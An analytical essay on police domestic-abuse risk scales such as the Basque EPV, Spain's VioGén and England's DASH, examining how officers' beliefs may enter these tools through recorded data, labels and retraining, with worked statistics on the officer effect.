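# Feedback Loops in Police Risk Scales: How Officers' Beliefs Can Enter a Scoring Tool Through Its Data and Retraining

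## What a police risk scale is and where its data come from

A police risk scale is a fixed list of questions about a case whose answers lead to a score or a risk level. Police forces use these scales mostly after a report of violence between partners, when an officer has little time to judge how much harm the suspect may do next and how much protection the victim needs. Officers make this judgement often. Domestic abuse accounts for about a fifth of recorded crime in Britain, more than 400,000 incidents a year, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025). In Spain, officers made over 7.1 million risk assessments between July 2007 and January 2025, according to the Interior Ministry's Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025).

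Developers build the scales from past police cases. In each case, someone went to the police, an officer asked questions and wrote down some of the answers, and at some point the police classified what had happened. Officers' ideas about what a dangerous partner looks like can affect what they ask and record, and so can end up in the scale. If developers later rebuild the scale from newer police records, those ideas may survive and may get stronger. Most of the evidence for this concerns one step at a time. Researchers have not observed the full loop from start to finish, so it remains an argument with some support from mathematical models and partial observations.

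### Computed scores and officers' grades

Each question on a scale, such as whether the suspect used a weapon, is called an item. Each item the officer marks as present adds points to a total, and the number of points it adds is its weight. The police treat the case as high risk if the total reaches a set number, called the cut-off.

The protection a victim receives depends on the risk level. Spain's protocol lists measures that officers must take at each level. In England and Wales, a high-risk grade sends the case to a multi-agency conference, where police and other services draw up a joint plan for the victim. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, note that victims with lower grades typically get little or no specialist follow-up, so a grade that is too low can have serious consequences for the victim.

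Some scales compute the risk level, including the EPV, the Basque police's 20-item scale for severe partner violence, and VioGén, the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for scoring and following cases of violence against women by partners. Tools that add up statistically chosen risk factors are called "actuarial". An officer may be able to change the result, which is called an override, but *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by the Eticas Foundation, reports that officers in Spain keep the automatic score in 95% of cases.

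With DASH, the domestic abuse questionnaire most police forces in England and Wales use, the officer ticks "yes", "no" or "don't know" and then personally sets the risk at standard, medium or high, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025). The College of Policing, the professional body for English and Welsh policing, told forces in *Understanding risk and vulnerability in the context of domestic abuse* (2015) that such questionnaires do not work with cut-off scores and that officers should avoid grading a case solely by the number of "yes" answers. The College's newer questionnaire, DARA, has 18 questions and no score.

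In practice, the distinction is less clear. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police, two English forces that were developing a machine-learning tool called DARAT, reported that forces use DASH in different ways and impose arguably arbitrary cut-offs. Kent and colleagues argue that DASH works as a prediction whatever its designers intended, because the grade decides who gets help. The distinction still matters because officers' beliefs affect an actuarial scale through the answers on the form and the old cases used to set its weights, while with DASH they can also affect the grade directly. That grade then goes into the records that somebody may use to build the next tool.

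Police use risk scales instead of relying only on experienced officers mostly because unaided judgement is less accurate. The College of Policing's *Risks and vulnerabilities* (2015) calls unaided judgement the least accurate approach and prone to the assessor's personal biases, while it describes calculation as more accurate but says it does not account for the context of a case. Kent and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies that compared tools directly with unstructured human judgement, and they conclude that the tools are generally more accurate. A scale is therefore partly meant to limit the influence of officers' hunches, but those hunches may re-enter through the data.

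### A made-up scale of four items

Suppose a police force builds its own scale from 100 old cases, of which officers have classified 20 as severe and 80 as non-severe. This classification is the label, which the scale is meant to reproduce. The developer counts how often each of four items appears on the forms in each group, and gives more points to items that separate the groups better.

| Item | Present in the 20 severe cases | Present in the 80 non-severe cases | Weight |
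|---|---|---|---|
| Used a weapon | 10 (50%) | 8 (10%) | 2 |
| Threatened to kill | 12 (60%) | 16 (20%) | 1 |
| Very jealous | 14 (70%) | 40 (50%) | 1 |
| Recent separation | 8 (40%) | 24 (30%) | 1 |

The weapon gets two points because it is five times as common among the severe cases. With only 100 cases, the gaps for jealousy and separation could easily be chance, and a real developer would want many more cases. Taking weights from data is generally good practice. According to Kent and colleagues, checklists that weight every item equally perform notably worse on average. But weights taken from data can only be as accurate as the forms that supply the data.

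Adding up the points gives each case a total between 0 and 5.

| Total score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Non-severe cases | 24 | 28 | 18 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

If the force sets the cut-off at 3, 11 of the 20 severe cases reach it. The scale's sensitivity, the share of severe cases it rates as severe, is therefore 55%. The other nine are false negatives, meaning severe cases rated as non-severe. Of the 80 non-severe cases, 70 score below the cut-off, so the scale's specificity, the share of non-severe cases it rates as non-severe, is 87.5%.

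Lowering the cut-off to 2 raises sensitivity to 80%, with four false negatives instead of nine. Specificity drops to 65%, and the police treat 28 non-severe cases as high risk instead of 10. Which cut-off is better depends on how bad one thinks a missed dangerous case is compared with an unnecessary intervention, and on how many officers are available.

Accuracy, the share of all cases rated correctly, is a poor guide here. At a cut-off of 3 the scale rates 81 of 100 cases correctly, but rating every case non-severe would get 80 right while missing every severe one. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) makes this point about the EPV, whose development data also contained about three times as many non-severe cases as severe ones.

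Another measure, the AUC ("area under the curve"), does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen severe case scores above a randomly chosen non-severe one, with ties counted as half. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. The severe case scores higher in 1,154 of them, lower in 200, and the same in 246, so the AUC is (1,154 + 123) / 1,600, or about 0.80. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2017 study that put VioGén's AUC between 0.658 and 0.8.

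All these figures measure agreement with the label. If officers wrongly classified some of the 100 cases, a scale that matched every label, including the wrong ones, would have perfect sensitivity, perfect specificity and an AUC of 1. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that officers' beliefs have not shaped the scale, unless the label comes from a source officers could not influence.

### Where police work enters the data

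Police-recorded data exist because an officer asked about something, judged it and wrote it down. This matters at five points, which roughly follow the order of a case.

A case must first reach the police to enter the data. The chance that a crime becomes known to them varies a lot with race, sex and age, according to research reviewed by Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*. A scale built on reported cases has no data on women whose cases were never reported. Valdivia and colleagues point out that a low score on such a scale means low compared with other men reported for violence, and that a judge could easily take it to mean almost no risk.

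In the interview that follows, a victim may refuse some questions, and an officer in a hurry may skip some. Many items also need interpretation, so two officers can hear the same story and disagree about whether the jealousy in it was "very intense". The officer effect is the part of the variation in recorded answers that depends on which officer filled in the form. Research in Practice, a British organisation that summarises research for social-care staff, links this effect to the officer's gender, ethnicity and professional position, among other things.

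Someone then classifies the case by severity. For the EPV, officers did this themselves after interviewing both partners and considering the crime scene. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, notice and record what fits an existing belief, can easily affect this step. An officer who has already decided that a case is severe may press harder for signs of jealousy, and an officer who is struck by signs of jealousy may be more likely to call the case severe. Either way, jealousy and severity appear together on the forms, and the developer cannot tell from them why.

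DARAT's developers labelled each case by what the police recorded over the following year: no domestic offence, some domestic offence, or one from a list of high-harm offences. This is an improvement because the attending officer does not set the label directly, but the label then depends on what the police do during that year. If they protect a victim well, or a court sends the suspect to prison, there may be no further offence, and a dangerous case is recorded as harmless. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when the decision under study causes an outcome to be missing or altered. The developers planned to use prison records to remove suspects who could not have offended. Removing the effect of police protection is harder, since nobody knows what would have happened without it.

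The last place officers' beliefs can enter the data is the definition of a repeat offence. A second assault counts only if it reaches the police and they record it as an offence of the right type. DARAT's developers acknowledge that they cannot see what people who live outside their area go on to do elsewhere. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* gives the example of marijuana possession. Estimates put marijuana use at roughly the same level across racial groups in the United States, yet courts have convicted Black Americans of possession at higher rates. A model trained on those convictions would rate Black Americans as riskier even when their behaviour was the same. Brookings adds that convictions for violent crime seem to track real rates of victimisation much better, so choosing the outcome carefully can avoid much of this bias. I am less sure this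 holds for violence between partners, which happens mostly in private and which the victim may have good reasons not to report.

### Copying a belief and amplifying it

Retraining means using newer cases to choose a scale's items, weights or cut-offs again, by hand or by machine learning. Developers have good reason to retrain, because laws, police practice and behaviour change and an unchanged scale slowly loses accuracy. A feedback loop exists when a tool's output changes the data that developers later use to retrain it.

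Discussions of the subject often merge the claim that a scale can copy a belief with the claim that the belief can then grow with each retraining. The jealousy item from the made-up scale shows the difference.

Suppose jealousy was actually equally common in both groups, at 70%, or 14 of the 20 severe cases and 56 of the 80 non-severe ones. The officers, however, expected jealousy to go with danger. They kept asking about it until they had an answer in cases that already looked bad, but sometimes let the question drop in milder ones, so 16 jealous men were not recorded as jealous. The forms therefore show jealousy in 70% of severe cases and 50% of non-severe ones, as in the table above. The developer sees this gap and gives jealousy a point. Nobody cheated and the arithmetic is correct, but the officers' belief became part of the scale in a single round of development.

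The weight can grow only if using the scale changes the records. Jealousy might now push more cases over the cut-off, so that officers visit those victims more often and discover more repeat incidents. Or officers might learn from the form that jealousy matters and ask about it even more unevenly than before. The gap in the next batch of cases might then be 75% against 40%, and the developer might raise the weight to two.

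The extra attention could also prevent violence. Jealous men would then have fewer recorded repeat offences, and retraining would lower the item's weight, even if it really did signal danger. Kent and colleagues describe this problem: when a high-risk person does not reoffend, the case is counted as a false positive, even if the intervention prevented the offence. The gap may also stay the same. A scale that is never retrained cannot amplify anything through its weights, although officers may still learn from its questions what to look for.

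Hampshire and Thames Valley Police warn that using their DARAT tool may change the data used to retrain it, and that biased recording, such as when officers spend less time with some groups, could become hard-coded in later decisions. DARAT also takes earlier DASH answers as inputs, so officers' past judgements feed directly into it. The forces reported checking the inputs for unwanted loops and finding none. But DARAT was still in development at the time and no officer was using it to make decisions, so the check could not show what happens once the tool's own results start to appear in the records.

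To show that a scale has copied an officer's belief, a researcher needs an account of the same cases that did not come through the officer, such as a separate interview with the victim. To show that the scale has amplified the belief, the researcher needs successive versions of the scale, the records that accumulated between them, and a way to tell a stronger belief from a real change in the violence.

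## How the Basque scale was built and why critics expect a loop

The EPV is a useful case because its designers published most of the steps they took and its critics have used it to argue that police risk scales can fall into a feedback loop. Officers of the Ertzaintza, the Basque police force, needed a quick way to judge how dangerous a reported man was. Enrique Echeburúa, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, and his colleagues designed the scale under an agreement with the Basque Government, and officers began using it in 2007.

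### From 58 questions to 20

The designers started with a 58-question interview based on their own clinical experience, earlier research and suggestions from the commanders of the Ertzaintza's gender violence unit, according to *Escala de Predicción del Riesgo de Violencia Grave contra la pareja* (Echeburúa, Amor and colleagues, 2010), the paper that later revised the scale. So before anyone had collected any data, senior officers had some say in which features of a case could end up in the scale.

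Between October 2005 and August 2006, officers interviewed both the men whose partners or former partners had reported them for violence and the women. *Assessing risk markers in intimate partner femicide and severe violence* (Echeburúa, Fernández-Montalvo and colleagues, 2009) describes the resulting 1,081 cases, of which the police had classified 269 as severe and 812 as less severe. A case was severe if the man had killed or tried to kill his partner, had used a weapon or dangerous object, or had caused injuries.

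The designers then compared the two groups. For yes-or-no questions they used the chi-squared test, which compares the actual counts with those expected if the answer were unrelated to severity. For example, officers recorded "very intense jealousy" in 76.6% of the severe cases and 55.9% of the less severe ones, according to Valdivia and colleagues. If officers answered this question in every case, they recorded such jealousy in about 206 severe cases and 454 less severe ones, or 660 in all. Severe cases were 24.9% of the whole sample, so about 164 of the 660 would be severe if jealousy and severity were unrelated. For each of the four groups (jealous or not, severe or not), the test squares the gap between the actual and expected counts and divides it by the expected count, then adds up the results. The sum here is about 36, and if jealousy and severity were unrelated, chance would produce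 a sum above 3.84 only one time in twenty.

To compare averages, such as the men's average ages, the designers used the t-test, which checks whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. Valdivia and colleagues object that the designers did not show that their data met the test's assumptions. I doubt this matters much with groups this large. A bigger limitation is that both tests can only show that a gap exists on the forms, so a gap that officers created by questioning some men's partners more persistently would pass as easily as a real one.

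The designers kept 20 of the 58 questions, mostly those that best separated the groups, though they also considered whether the questions made psychological sense together. In this first version, each question was worth one point. A total of 0 to 4 meant low risk, 5 to 9 moderate risk, and 10 or more high risk.

The same police force supplied both the answers and the labels, so confirmation bias could affect both. The definition of "severe" limits this somewhat, since a stabbing is severe whichever officer writes it up. The definition leaves more room for bias in borderline cases, such as whether a red mark on the arm is an injury or a thrown pan is a dangerous object.

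Some of the items also overlap with the definition of "severe". The scale has items for threats with weapons or dangerous objects, physical violence likely to cause injury, and a clear intention to cause serious injury. A man who attacked his partner with a knife was in the severe group by definition and would also collect points on these items. Valdivia and colleagues report that intentional injuries, weapons, danger of death and jealousy separated the groups best. It's hardly surprising that the first three did well, since they are close to being part of the label. Officers' expectations could matter most for jealousy, which is further from the label.

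The label also described violence that had already happened when the woman went to the police. The designers tested whether the scale could tell severe past violence from less severe past violence, while officers use it to estimate what a man will do next. Past violence probably predicts future violence fairly well, but the 2005–2006 data could not show how well.

### What the first version caught and missed

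With a cut-off of 10, the scale flagged 129 of the 269 severe cases and missed 140. It also wrongly flagged 151 of the 812 less severe cases. The table shows the results for other cut-offs. The counts are calculated from percentages that Valdivia and colleagues give, based on the designers' own results.

| Cut-off | Severe cases caught | Severe cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 224 | 45 | 444 |
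| 8 | about 175 | about 94 | about 280 |
| 10 | 129 | 140 | 151 |
| 12 | about 78 | about 191 | about 49 |

The designers defended the cut-off of 10 as a reasonable balance between detecting severely violent men and labelling too many others that way. Valdivia and colleagues think that missing a dangerous man is much worse than watching a less dangerous one too closely, and they suggest that a lower cut-off, such as 6, would catch more of the severe cases. A cut-off of 6 would also class 668 of the 1,081 men as high risk, and a police force may not have enough officers to handle that many.

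Only 45 severe cases scored 5 or less, so at least 95 of the 140 severe cases the tool missed scored between 6 and 9, which the designers called moderate risk. The critics' best-known claim, that the tool classed more than half of high-risk cases as low risk, is therefore not quite right. A woman whose case is rated moderate may still get too little protection, but she is not in the same position as one whose case the police consider low risk.

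The published figures probably overstate the scale's accuracy. The designers tested it on the same 1,081 cases they had used to choose the items, and several of those items overlapped with the label. Even with both advantages, the AUC was only 0.69.

### How officers apply the jealousy and "foreigner" items

The police user guide, which Valdivia and colleagues translate, describes a very jealous man as one who is very insecure in the relationship and intensely afraid of losing his partner. It does not explain where "intense" jealousy becomes "very intense". Oskar Fernandez, the Ertzaintza chief inspector who developed the computer platform for these cases, responds to this criticism in AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* that jealousy is sometimes so "obvious" that one need not be a psychologist to notice it. That must be true of some men, but officers ticked the item for about 61% of all the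 men in the original sample, including more than half of those in the less severe group, so they can't have been reserving it for the obvious cases.

Another item covers serious threats or death threats in the past month. According to the guide, officers should consider whether the man's profile suggests he would carry them out. An officer who does this is already judging how dangerous the man is, and the scale then uses that judgement as evidence of how dangerous he is.

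The first item on the form is whether the man or the woman is of foreign origin. The guide defines this as coming from, or being a national of, a foreign country. But Fernandez told AlgorithmWatch that the item refers to people from a culture other than the Western one, so a French person would not count. The police do not appear to have a list of countries, and each officer decides. About half of the foreign men in the sample for the 2010 revision were Latin American, and two officers could easily disagree about whether Latin America is part of the West. The designers also counted Portuguese men in that sample as foreign, although under Fernandez's rule they presumably shouldn't get the point. So the designers and the officers on duty may have been using different definitions of foreign origin.

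In the original data, foreign men made up 35.7% of the severe group and 25.9% of the less severe group, which suggests the item may reflect more than prejudice. In their April 2022 preprint, Valdivia and colleagues seem to dispute this interpretation. A footnote gives the severe share as 31% among foreign offenders and 36% among Spanish ones, which would make the Spanish men more dangerous.

The second figure cannot be right. Foreign men made up 35.7% of the 269 severe cases, or about 96, and 25.9% of the 812 less severe cases, or about 210. So about 31% of the 306 foreign men were in the severe group, compared with 22% of the 775 Spanish men. Severe cases were 24.9% of the total, so the rates for the two groups can't both be higher than that. The 36% may be the share of foreigners among severe offenders, copied into the wrong place. The version published in the journal *AI & Society* in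 2024 does not include the footnote.

Valdivia and colleagues also contrast the designers' finding with national figures for 2008, when foreign men committed 36.8% of the killings of women by partners in Spain. But that share is almost the same as the 35.7% in the Basque severe group. If anything, it supports the designers, because officers' expectations affect whether a killing gets recorded much less than whether a bruise does. This does not mean that being foreign makes a man dangerous. Foreign men may differ from Spanish men in age, income or housing, and foreign women may wait longer before they go to the police, so that only the worse cases become known.

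### The 2010 revision

By 2010 the Ertzaintza had used the EPV for about three years. The designers had noticed that some items were more informative than others and that officers often left questions unanswered, so they revised the scale to create the EPV-R.

When Echeburúa and colleagues changed the points, they used 450 new cases from complaints made in 2008, all of which officers had already scored with the EPV. Valdivia and colleagues mistakenly write in the journal version that the designers added no new data. The designers had to leave out another 1,412 cases because the forms were incomplete, so they worked with about a quarter of the forms. In the cases they used, an officer had managed to get an answer to every question, and there is no reason to think that these cases were typical.

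The designers set each item's points by comparing it with the scale's own total. They had no new label to use instead, since nobody had sorted the 450 cases into severe and less severe or followed the men to find out what they did next. For jealousy, they added up each man's points on the other 19 items and calculated the correlation between that sum and the tick for jealousy. Items with a correlation above 0.27 got three points, those between 0.19 and 0.26 got two, and those below 0.19 got one. The table shows eight of the 20 items.

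| Item | Correlation with the rest of the scale | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear intention to cause serious injury | 0.480 | 1 | 3 |
| Victim feared for her life in the past month | 0.430 | 1 | 3 |
| Very intense jealousy or controlling behaviour | 0.387 | 1 | 3 |
| Threats with weapons or dangerous objects | 0.272 | 1 | 3 |
| Physical violence likely to cause injury | 0.266 | 1 | 2 |
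| Sexual assault within the relationship | 0.198 | 1 | 2 |
| Recent separation | 0.027 | 1 | 1 |
| Foreign origin of the man or the woman | 0.000 | 1 | 1 |

This method gives more points to items that officers tend to tick together with many others. Officers may tick them together because dangerous men really do have many of these features at once. But an officer who strongly dislikes a man may also be more generous with every item that calls for judgement, such as cruelty, jealousy or the intention to injure. These items would then rise and fall together, and the method would give them three points each. An officer can't be generous in the same way about whether a couple separated last month. The items at the bottom of the table mostly leave less to the officer's impression, as we would expect if impressions had shaped the weights. But we would expect the same pattern if they had not, since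 threats, fear and escalating violence naturally belong together, and we can't tell from the 450 forms which explanation is right.

Rare items also get lower correlations for purely mathematical reasons. Officers recorded sexual assault in only 25 of the 450 cases, and an item that is nearly always absent can't correlate very highly with anything spread out over the whole range of scores. The item's two points are therefore weak evidence that sexual assault is less dangerous than jealousy. Some of the boundaries between point values are also too fine for the data. Threats with weapons got three points and violence likely to cause injury got two because their correlations differed by 0.006, although chance alone could easily shift either correlation by 0.04.

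The foreign-origin item had no connection with the rest of the scale, but the designers kept it to preserve the coherence of the original 20 items. Its weight fell from 1 point out of 20 in the first version to 1 out of 48 in the EPV-R, while jealousy went from 1 out of 20 to 3 out of 48.

On the published form, an item scores either nothing or its full value, so jealousy is worth 0 or 3. The officer decides whether the jealousy is intense enough to count, and that decision now moves the total by three points. Valdivia and colleagues complained in the preprint that the guide has no instructions for choosing between 0, 1, 2 and 3, and AlgorithmWatch describes the scoring in a similar way, but officers do not choose how many points to give.

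The revision also introduced a rule for unanswered questions, which lets an officer's expectations change the score even if every recorded answer is correct. The EPV-R is valid if the officer has answered at least 12 items, including six of the 11 that are worth three points. A conversion table then estimates the missing answers from the recorded ones. Suppose an officer asks only the six three-point questions that seem relevant and hears "yes" to five of them. That makes 15 points, which the table converts to 27. Even if all the lower-value items are absent, the case is high risk, because the 2010 cut-off for high risk is 24. If the officer had asked the other five three-point questions and heard "no" each time, the total would have stayed at 15, which is moderate. Officers who mostly ask about what they expect to find will get higher scores than officers who ask about everything.

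The designers checked whether officers agreed with one another by having two officers independently assess 72 cases. Their total scores had a correlation of 0.73, which is decent for a short police form. Supervisors also reviewed the forms. These checks would catch a careless officer or one with unusual opinions, but not a belief that most of the force shared, because officers with the same belief would agree.

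### Replies from researchers and the police

*Misconceptions about intimate partner violence risk assessment algorithm in the Basque Country* (2025) is a reply, accepted by *AI & Society*, to the journal's 2024 article by Valdivia and colleagues. It mainly objects that the figure of more than 50% comes from a pilot version, not the 2010 revision or the system that the police have used since May 2013. It also objects that Valdivia and colleagues relied on one judge's opinion and assumed that a judge's opinion is better than a tool, although research has generally found the opposite.

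The objection about versions is fair, because the 140 missed cases come from the first EPV at a cut-off that officers no longer use. But the critics had little else to work with, because the designers did not publish the EPV-R's sensitivity or specificity when they introduced it. Their 2010 paper repeats the original scale's accuracy figures and lists validating the new version as future work. The revised items may well do better. *Validación Argentina de la Escala de Predicción del Riesgo de Violencia Grave* (Torres Barbero and Ávalos, 2025) has since reported a validation of an Argentine version, but it provides little evidence about how Basque officers fill in the form.

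Fernandez defends the scale on the grounds that no victim under the Ertzaintza's protection has been murdered since 2011. AlgorithmWatch adds that 20 women were killed in gender violence cases in the Basque Country between 2011 and 2020, and that the Basque Institute for Women's figures do not show whether any of them had police protection. Evaluating this defence would require knowing how many of the 20 had gone to the police, what scores they got, and whether the police count a woman rated low risk as protected. The scale could give dangerous cases low scores even if no woman it rated high risk was killed.

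The police have changed the cut-offs since 2010. The EPV-R originally had three risk levels, but Fernandez describes four, with medium risk above 10 points, high above 18 and severe above 24. A man with 20 points was a moderate risk under the 2010 rules and is now a high risk, so the change probably reduced the number of dangerous cases that officers underrate. COP's *Evaluación de la escala EVP-R*, an assessment of the test on the website of Spain's psychologists' association, dates the last revision to 2010. The force probably moved the thresholds without changing the items or points, but I have found no account of the data behind the new thresholds.

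### The argument for a loop

Valdivia and colleagues set out the loop in a short passage of the 2022 preprint. They took the idea from Lum and Isaac's work on software that predicts where crimes will happen, and applied it to the EPV-R. Written out as steps, the argument is this:

1. Officers believe that some feature, such as being an immigrant, is more common in cases of severe violence.
2. Officers conduct the interviews and gather the evidence, so the feature appears more often in the records of cases that they already considered severe.
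3. The designers build the scale from these records and give the feature points.
4. Later, the designers retrain the scale on cases that it has rated as severe.
5. This reinforces the officers' belief, and women whose cases do not match it are worse off.

The earlier version of the paper says that the EPV-R "could be susceptible" to a loop, but offers no evidence that one has occurred. The 2024 journal version omits this passage. It instead discusses false negatives and the difficulty of measuring jealousy, and a footnote refers readers interested in police bias to a newspaper article. It doesn't explain the change. The passage may have been cut for space, and its omission doesn't mean the argument was retracted. The steps of the argument are worth checking separately because some are better supported than others.

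There is little direct evidence about what Basque officers believed in 2005. Police commanders suggested some of the 58 questions, so they presumably thought those features mattered. Fernandez's remarks about different cultural understandings of a relationship are more explicit, but he made them after the force had been using a form with a foreign-origin item for well over a decade, so he may have learned the belief from the form.

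The paper's example doesn't fit well with the claim that beliefs distort the records. Officers can usually tell from a man's papers whether he is a foreigner, at least under the guide's definition, so they can't easily record it more often in severe cases than in mild ones. The belief would have to affect the label, by making an officer more willing to classify a foreigner's violence as severe, but the label depended on weapons and injuries. Jealousy would have been a much better example, because the officer has to draw it out in conversation and decide whether it is intense enough, and nothing in the file would show that another officer might have decided differently.

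The designers turned differences in the records into points, which is how such scales are built. The chi-squared value for foreign offenders is about 10, far lower than for jealousy but still well above 3.84, the usual significance threshold. In the first version, though, weak and strong items each got one point. Officers who exaggerated a feature could therefore help get it into the scale but couldn't give it extra weight.

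The step about retraining is partly true, which the preprint misses. The 2010 revision retrained the EPV on cases that officers had already scored with it. The designers judged each item against the scale's total score, which is related to, but not the same as, using its high-risk rating as a label, as the argument describes. An item could therefore gain points only by agreeing with the rest of the scale. If officers' impressions had affected many items in 2005 and 2006, and still did in 2008, the new weights would favour those items.

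The one documented retraining had mixed effects on the two items under discussion. The foreign-origin item, which worried the critics most and is the basis of their argument, lost more than half of its share of the total, while jealousy gained a little. A loop would require a further revision based on cases scored with the EPV-R, and the only later revision for which there is any evidence is the change in cut-offs.

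The hardest step to check is whether women are worse off when their cases don't match officers' beliefs. The scale missed 140 severe cases and caught 129, but nobody has published a comparison of the two groups. The designers' definition of severity would be enough to explain some of the misses. They defined it by weapons and injuries, so they selected items that are good at detecting those, and a man who terrifies his partner without touching her will tend to score low. This seems to have happened in the stalking case that opens Valdivia and colleagues' paper, and it would have happened even if no officer had any preconceptions.

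Officers can partly make up for this because they may raise the EPV-R's risk level, though they may never lower it. Fernandez told AlgorithmWatch that they normally do raise it. This protects a woman only if the officer thinks the scale has underrated her case, so it doesn't help when the officer and the scale are wrong in the same way, which is what the critics have in mind. The force doesn't count how often officers raise the level, so there is no record of which kinds of cases they think the scale underrates. Testing the loop argument in the Basque Country would require that record.

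## How the interviewing officer changes the answers

The feedback-loop argument about the Basque scale depends on officers asking about some things more persistently than others, but nobody has published data on how Basque officers conducted their interviews. The best evidence on this step comes from England. *The ‘officer effect’ in risk assessment for domestic abuse* (Myhill, Hohl and Johnson, 2023) compared what different officers recorded on DASH. The officer asks the victim its 27 yes-or-no questions, usually at the scene.

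The researchers had all 118,512 DASH forms that one medium-to-large English force completed between March 2018 and April 2021. About 3,080 officers filled them in, an average of 38.5 each. They also drew on about 580 hours of watching officers at work in other forces, which helps to explain the numbers.

### Measuring the officer effect

Suppose one officer records a jealous or controlling partner on 4 of 40 forms and a colleague does so on 13 of 40. Some of that difference is luck, since they went to different homes. Myhill and colleagues estimated how much more officers differ than luck would explain. They fitted this model to each question separately:

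logit P(yᵢⱼ = 1 | uⱼ) = β₀ + uⱼ, with uⱼ ~ N(0, σ²)

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 if officer j recorded a "yes" on form i. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and using it keeps the model's probabilities between 0 and 1. β₀ is the log-odds of a "yes" for an average officer, and uⱼ is officer j's shift from that level, which is positive for officers who record "yes" more often than the average officer. The model assumes that these shifts follow a bell curve around zero with variance σ². It is called a random-intercept model because each officer has a separate starting level.

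The intra-class correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in answers associated with which officer fills in the form. Researchers usually calculate it for this kind of model as σ² / (σ² + π²/3), where π²/3, about 3.29, represents the variation between forms filled in by the same officer. The ICC ranges from 0, where the officer makes no difference to the answers, to 1, where only the officer makes a difference. An ICC of 0.17 does not mean that 17% of the answers are wrong.

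Officers answered "yes" to the question about control and jealousy on 20% of forms, and the question has an ICC of 0.17. If the usual formula applies, the standard deviation between officers (σ) is about 0.82. An officer one standard deviation below the average would then record control or jealousy on roughly 9% of forms, and an officer one standard deviation above it on roughly 33%. For injury in the current incident, the same calculation gives about 8% and 20%.

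| DASH question (shortened) | Forms with "yes" | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Current incident caused injury | 13.9% | 0.07 |
| Victim pregnant or has a recent baby | 8.2% | 0.08 |
| Victim very frightened | 34.0% | 0.13 |
| Abuser controls everything or is excessively jealous | 20.1% | 0.17 |
| Abuser has tried to strangle, choke, suffocate or drown victim | 8.8% | 0.20 |
| Abuser has used weapons or objects | 6.7% | 0.22 |
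| Victim isolated from family and friends | 9.5% | 0.22 |
| Abuser has been in trouble with the police | 38.4% | 0.27 |
| Sexual coercion or abuse | 4.3% | 0.29 |
| Abuser has hurt someone else | 11.0% | 0.32 |

The total number of "yes" answers, which averages 4.4 per form, also has an ICC of 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC of 0.1 or more is a large effect. In the published figures, 24 of the 27 questions exceed 0.1, although the number given in the paper's text is 22.

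Myhill and colleagues conclude that the officer matters most for questions about controlling and coercive behaviour and least for physical injury. They are clearly right about injury, but I think the claim about control needs qualifying. Two of them had earlier sorted most of the DASH questions into groups. The seven questions they assigned to coercive control have an average ICC of 0.21, and so do the six they assigned to physical violence. Without the question about the current injury, the physical group averages 0.23. So the officer matters about as much for past strangulation or weapon use as for control. The officer seems to matter less for things that are easy to see or ask about, such as a cut lip or a pregnancy, than for what the victim has to tell the officer about the past.

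The ICC of 0.27 for the question of whether a man has been in trouble with the police is oddly high on this reading, because the police hold their own records of that. Perhaps some officers look him up and others write down only what the victim knows.

Questions later in the form also tend to have a higher ICC, with a correlation of 0.41. This may be because officers stop early or hurry towards the end, or because victims tire of answering.

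### How solid the numbers are

Myhill and colleagues put the interviewer's share of the variation in ordinary surveys at 0.015 to 0.032, which would make the officer effect for jealousy at least five times the normal size. But the source they cite, *The interviewer contribution to variability in response times in face-to-face interview surveys* (Sturgis, Maslovskaya, Durrant and colleagues, 2021), measured how long each question took, not what people answered. Interviewers accounted for about 3% of the variation in those times.

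The comparison also makes the officer effect look larger because the model works in log-odds, which usually gives a higher ICC than the recorded ticks would. For the jealousy question, the same spread between officers accounts for about 10% of the variation in the ticks. That is still about three times the upper survey figure, so the officer effect remains large.

Even a modest ICC matters if each officer completes many forms. A University of Michigan guide to survey methods gives 1 + ρ(m − 1) as the factor by which interviewers inflate the variance of an estimate, where ρ is the ICC and m is the average number of interviews each person conducts. With an ICC of 0.17 and an average of 38.5 forms per officer, the factor is about 7.4. The 118,512 forms therefore estimate the average score about as precisely as 16,000 forms each completed by a different officer.

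A more serious problem is that officers were not assigned to cases at random. An officer who works weekend nights in a town centre will meet different couples from one who works weekdays in a village. *The anchoring method*, a paper on estimating interviewer effects without random assignment, warns that apparent interviewer effects can reflect only the areas where interviewers work. Myhill and colleagues do not list this among their limitations. It is somewhat reassuring that answers about injury, pregnancy and child contact barely cluster by officer, as they should if officers attended very different kinds of cases. Differences between cases probably explain part of the officer effect, but it would be surprising if they explained most of it.

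The force's data also had no identifier for victims, so the researchers could not tell which forms concerned the same woman. This could matter a lot, because in research they cite, over 40% of the domestic abuse incidents that police attended involved the same victim and offender. Myhill and colleagues think the omission makes their estimates conservative, which is plausible if different officers attend each time. But if the same officer keeps going back to the same couple, the similar answers would look like an officer effect.

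When no "yes" was recorded, the researchers also could not tell whether the victim had said no, she had refused to answer, or the officer had never asked. This limits what the model can show, because these are the differences one would want to know about.

The ICC also measures only differences between officers, so, like the Basque designers' check on pairs of officers, it can't reveal a habit or belief that the whole force shares.

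### What researchers saw officers do

The fieldwork comes from three projects between 2012 and 2020 in six forces, none of them the force that supplied the 118,512 forms. Researchers interviewed officers, rode along for whole shifts and watched officers question victims. Myhill and colleagues say they deliberately concentrated on shortcomings and had also seen many careful assessments. The fieldwork therefore shows that certain practices exist, but not how common they are.

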